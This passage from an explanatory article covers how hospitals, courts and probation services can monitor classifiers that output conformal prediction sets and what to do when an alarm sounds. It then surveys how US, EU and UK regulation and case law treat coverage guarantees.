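| Inputs, such as age or scanner model | New patients or equipment | A new meaning for the same inputs |
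| Share of each predicted label | An outbreak or a faulty scanner | Which of the two is the cause |
| Reviewers' overrides | Disagreement with the system | Released cases, and mistakes that reviewers accept |

In Eniolade's kidney study, these signals would have clearly revealed the loss of coverage in one model but missed it in another. A model based on decision trees returned empty sets for 3% of the Indian test patients and 53% of the Boston patients. For the logistic regression model, the share of single-label sets rose from 93% to 100%, so the model appeared more certain even though its coverage fell sharply.

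Simple checks found several faults at the Mayo Clinic. The weekly runs of one brain-imaging algorithm dropped to zero because someone had changed the description of a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. Another algorithm, which outlines arteries, often failed on images from new CT scanners. Each failure looked different, and the team discovered only in an annual review that the images were larger and the slices thinner than the algorithm could handle. The team then stopped sending it such images. In these cases the algorithms produced no result, which is much easier to notice than a wrong prediction set.

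Hospitals can also compare the system's predictions with those of other models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, did this for a hemorrhage detector on 2,919 studies and used the results to sort its predictions by how much confidence they deserved. This works without access to a commercial product's internals, but several models can make the same mistake.

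Reviewers' corrections are harder to interpret. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that lets doctors agree or disagree with a result and enter the correct label. A rise in disagreement deserves investigation, but a fall may only mean that doctors have stopped checking. At the Mayo Clinic, a spike in responses to one algorithm came from a new user who had responded by mistake.

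Some hospitals may prefer a fixed set of test cases, which five radiology societies suggested in a joint statement covered by the news site AuntMinnie. Running the system on the same cases every month can reveal that a software update has changed its answers, but not that the patients have changed. For this reason, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check other AI systems, recommends combining fixed cases with clinicians' review of new ones.

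The first four signals in the table can't detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and labels. The prediction sets depend only on the inputs, so the set sizes, the share of empty sets and the predicted labels all stay the same. In the earlier theft example, a new statute cut coverage from 95% to 80%, and all four signals would have looked normal. Lawyers who knew the new law might have started to override the sets, but only in the cases they reviewed.

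### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. An interview study, *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, takes its title from the lack of clear responsibility for this work. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a US nonprofit, is looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI advised hospitals that buy such devices to decide who may switch one off and how staff would notice it failing.

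The plan below is a synthesis, and each hospital would have to adjust the numbers.

| Trigger | Who responds | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A planned change, such as a new scanner, treatment or statute | The doctor or lawyer in charge of the system | Stop automatic release of affected cases before the change takes effect |
| Unusual inputs, set sizes or overrides | The person in charge and IT staff, the same day | Look for a technical fault and audit 100 recent releases |
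| The gambler's wealth passes $20 | The person in charge | Double the share of releases that get an audit |
| The wealth passes $100, overall or in any class or group | The person in charge and the safety committee | Stop automatic release and send every case to ordinary review |

In the 220-case example, the wealth passes $20 after about 145 cases on average. A hospital may decide to stop releasing patients after fewer cases. The extra reviews from a false alarm are less harmful than the deaths a late one can cause, so a 10% limit on the chance of a false alarm could be reasonable. The alarm would then sound when the wealth reaches $10, after about 110 cases.

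The hospital needs enough staff to review every patient if it stops using the system to release them. In the example with 560 releases per 1,000 patients, the number needing review would rise from 440 to 1,000. Staff would also have to go back to patients whom the system had already released. The hospital should therefore keep each patient's inputs, scores and prediction set, along with the threshold in use at the time, so that staff can identify the patients most at risk and review them first.

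Before recalibrating, the team should look for a technical fault, because new thresholds can hide one. If there is no fault, recalibration is enough when the model still ranks patients about as well as before and the hospital has enough labelled cases from after the change. The team should then test the recalibrated system on separate cases to check that it meets the original limits on releases and review load.

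If the model can no longer distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, the hospital should retrain or withdraw it. The hospital should also withdraw the model if nobody can find the cause of the errors, or if it can no longer get the labels it needs to check the model. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends defining failure in advance and having a plan for safe removal. The hospital should also use that plan if the supplier goes out of business.

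Where monitoring is impossible, the same framework suggests a "sunset" clause, under which approval expires after a short period unless the system passes a new validation. This would suit the probation tool, whose errors take two years to appear. The department could approve it for one year at a time and renew only if the tool passes validation on the latest group of people with complete outcomes.

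## What do regulators and the law require?

A probation department can choose to set an expiry date for a classifier, but the law imposes other conditions. None of the rules discussed here mentions conformal prediction or makes a coverage guarantee sufficient. For medical devices, coverage measured on real patients can count as evidence. Measured coverage is of little use to someone who wants to contest a decision about their own treatment or liberty.

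| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What coverage contributes |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on AI devices across their life cycle | Draft since January 2025, not binding | Evidence, if measured on patients |
| US guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Final since December 2024, current version from August 2025, not binding | A possible test for a new threshold |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Evidence of accuracy |
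| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Evidence of accuracy |
| EU data protection law on automated decisions | In force | Almost nothing |
| Wisconsin's limits on risk scores in sentencing | In force since 2016 | Evidence of local validation |
| FUTURE-AI guideline | Voluntary | A partial answer to its request for calibrated uncertainty |

### Evidence for the FDA

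The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes the evidence manufacturers should submit on all three routes. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing this draft is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

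Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how they chose any thresholds and calibrated the model's output. The public summary of the device should also describe the statistical confidence of its predictions, where applicable. A coverage figure would fit there, but it needs careful wording because the FDA treats misunderstood information as a risk that manufacturers have to control. A label with the phrase "95% confidence" could lead doctors to read coverage as a probability for one patient.

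The coverage theorem can't replace test results. The FDA recommends setting a performance goal in advance and comparing it with a confidence limit, usually from a two-sided 95% interval, which is stricter than the one-sided test used earlier. To support an event-release rate below 1%, a manufacturer would need 368 sick patients without a release instead of 299. Test data should generally come from sites not used in development, and three or more sites in different parts of the US may be appropriate.

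Manufacturers should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. But they need enough patients in a group for a statistical test only if they make a specific claim about that group. A skin classifier could therefore reach the market after being tested on too few melanomas on dark skin to verify a strict limit for that group.

The draft's advice on quality-control algorithms is especially relevant to systems that withhold an answer. These algorithms may mislabel difficult images as low quality and discard them, which makes the model look more accurate. The FDA suggests reporting how many cases the algorithm discards and repeating the analysis as if the model had failed on all of them. A manufacturer could treat empty sets and "indeterminate" results the same way.

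The FDA also wants to know whether a device gives the same output when a different operator or machine measures the same patient. Coverage doesn't measure this. Two photographs of one benign mole might produce the sets "benign mole" and "melanoma or benign mole". Both contain the true label, but the first could send the patient home and the second to a dermatologist.

For imaging devices that help a doctor decide, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. Coverage describes the model alone, so it would be supporting evidence at most.

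No known public summary of an FDA-authorized device mentions conformal prediction. Some devices may still use it, since a summary can describe a device's performance without naming every statistical method used.

### Monitoring and decision support

FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, but the agency can attach binding "special controls" to a type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists an order codifying such controls for software that analyses images from a swallowed camera. The controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

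A monitoring plan can be a special control too, or a condition of premarket approval. For a 510(k) device, the FDA generally doesn't require a plan unless a special control does, which may help explain why so few AI products have one. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but reporting depends on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to the device. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. It also asked about monitoring after sale in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, announced in FDA (2026). Neither document requires anyone to measure coverage.

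A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on it. A classifier of skin photographs or CT scans therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does a system that releases patients without a professional's review.

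A model that uses only written records might qualify, but adding prediction sets wouldn't make it more likely to. The coverage figure doesn't explain why each diagnosis is in a set of three, even though the set looks like a list of options for the doctor to weigh. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these rules to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A prediction set with one diagnosis doesn't establish that only one option is appropriate, because the set may have left out the right diagnosis.

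### Does a new threshold need approval?

Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve future changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The changes must generally stay within the device's intended use (FDA Law Blog, 2025).

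These plans are for changes that would otherwise require a new submission, including those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new conformal threshold would often be such a change because it alters which patients the system releases. The table applies these principles to four cases, but the FDA could decide differently about a particular device.

| Change | Likely treatment |
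|---|---|
| A hospital sets its threshold at installation, using a procedure the FDA has reviewed | Part of the original device |
| The manufacturer computes a new threshold from recent cases | A change plan or a new submission |
| The threshold adjusts itself after every case | A change plan that covers automatic updates |
| The system starts to release patients when it used to sort the waiting list | A new submission, because the intended use has changed |

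The first row relies on the life-cycle draft, which allows for devices whose operating points a hospital can configure. The third row relies on Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), which includes automatic updates in the scope of change plans. That document is a transcript of a version that the FDA has since replaced. The FDA encourages manufacturers of systems that update automatically to discuss them with the agency early in development.

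A plan for the skin clinic could allow a new melanoma threshold each year, computed from at least 200 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. The manufacturer would adopt the threshold only if the system released at most two of 628 other melanomas and sent no more than 60% of patients to a dermatologist. Departing from the plan generally requires a new submission, according to the consultancy StarFish Medical, and the label must describe changes made under the plan.

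Such a plan is too slow for emergencies. If 3% of patients have melanoma, finding 628 cases requires screening about 21,000 patients. A hospital that loses coverage after a scanner change should therefore stop automatic release while the manufacturer collects the data.

### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation normally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The software moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A system that sends home patients with melanoma could well belong in class III.

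An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in all three classes. The manufacturer must show through a clinical evaluation that the benefits outweigh the risks, state the limits of a diagnostic device's accuracy, and keep collecting data after sale. Coverage for each diagnostic label could help describe those limits, but it can't show that patients benefit.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that a notified body must assess. These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, lists law enforcement in the first group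 and medical devices in the second.

The Act's treatment of medical devices could still change. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists a new relief mechanism for particular sectors. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly.

As the Act stands, four of its duties are closely related to conformal prediction:

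- Risk management. Providers must test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. A coverage target is such a threshold, but a system meant to find melanoma needs a target for melanoma cases, not just an average.
- Accuracy. The system must be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must state the accuracy measures and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. The Act sets no minimum figure.
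- Human oversight. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The strict system described earlier, in which people had to choose from the set, would be hard to reconcile with this duty even though it made them more accurate.
- Post-market monitoring. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Set sizes alone would be weak evidence of continued accuracy.

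The Act has a rule similar to the FDA's change plans. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't require a new assessment. Scheduled recalibration seems to fit the purpose of this rule, although changing only a fixed model's threshold is a borderline case of learning. Providers can also combine the Act's testing and documentation with those for the Medical Device Regulation.

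### British rules and the FUTURE-AI guideline

Great Britain has its own device rules, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. The agency also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on the regulatory problems that AI devices raise. Neither the duties nor the programme sets a standard for coverage. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* covers a discussion between British and American officials about generative AI, which matters little to a classifier with a fixed list of labels.

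FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline on trustworthy AI in healthcare, comes closer to requiring something like conformal prediction. Kladny and colleagues write that it explicitly demands calibrated uncertainty outputs. Manufacturers have no legal duty to follow it, but it could acquire some force if a hospital wrote it into a purchase contract, or if a court in a negligence case treated it as evidence of good practice.

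Prediction sets don't fully meet the demand either. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% probability of melanoma actually have it. A conformal system can reach its coverage target without being calibrated, as the broken classifier that listed every diagnosis did.

### Risk scores in court

American courts have allowed risk scores but restricted their role. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicted reoffending by a secret method. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for a sentence.

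The court also required written warnings for judges, including that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. A department that calibrated a conformal tool on local cases and monitored its coverage would have a good response to the warnings about validation and monitoring, but none to the warning about group data, because coverage is also a group average.

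Later rulings and laws have given defendants more access to risk assessment tools. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court held that a man on probation was entitled to see the full risk assessment behind his conditions. A 2019 Idaho law opens pretrial risk tools, and the data used to build and validate them, to public inspection. With that access, a defence lawyer could check how old a conformal tool's calibration cases were and how many came from people like the defendant.

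Canada's prison service used risk tools on Indigenous prisoners for years without checking that the tools worked for them. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the country's Supreme Court held that this breached the service's statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep accurate information. The relevant evidence in such a case would be coverage among Indigenous prisoners, not average coverage.

The EU AI Act classes many tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk if police, prosecutors or the authorities that carry out sentences use them. It also classes AI that helps a judge interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk. A law firm's forecasts for its clients and a litigant's document search fall outside these categories, because no such authority uses them.

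Since February 2025, the Act has also prohibited using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A probation tool that fell under the ban would be unlawful even if its prediction sets had perfect coverage.

### The right to contest a decision

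Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, but when the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest it. The exceptions are narrower for health data. If sending a patient home counts as a significant decision, which seems likely when the patient may have cancer, a clinic would need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest to automate it fully. A separate directive sets similar limits on automated decisions by police and other criminal justice authorities.

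Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily avoid these rules. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a prediction set could itself be the decision if an officer almost always follows it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions for less sensitive data, but whether human involvement was "meaningful" still matters under the Act. A record of how often reviewers reject the set would be better evidence of meaningful involvement than any coverage figure.

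People can also ask how an automated decision came about. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain in an understandable way how it used the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A statement that 95% of sets contain the true label would not be enough either, because it doesn't explain how that person's data led to the result.

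### Evidence and guidance for judges

Coverage would matter more if a party offered a classifier's output as evidence. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), US federal judges have considered a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific testimony. Proposed Rule 707, released for comment in August 2025, would extend the standards for expert testimony to machine output that a party offers without an expert.

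The judge would need the error rate for the kind of output offered as evidence. For example, a lawyer who offered a single-label set from Saka's combined system with Claude should disclose that such sets were wrong 22% of the time, not just that coverage was about 91%.

Current guidance leaves the decision to the judge. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, from July 2025, warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. Neither sets an accuracy level above which a judge may delegate the decision to AI.
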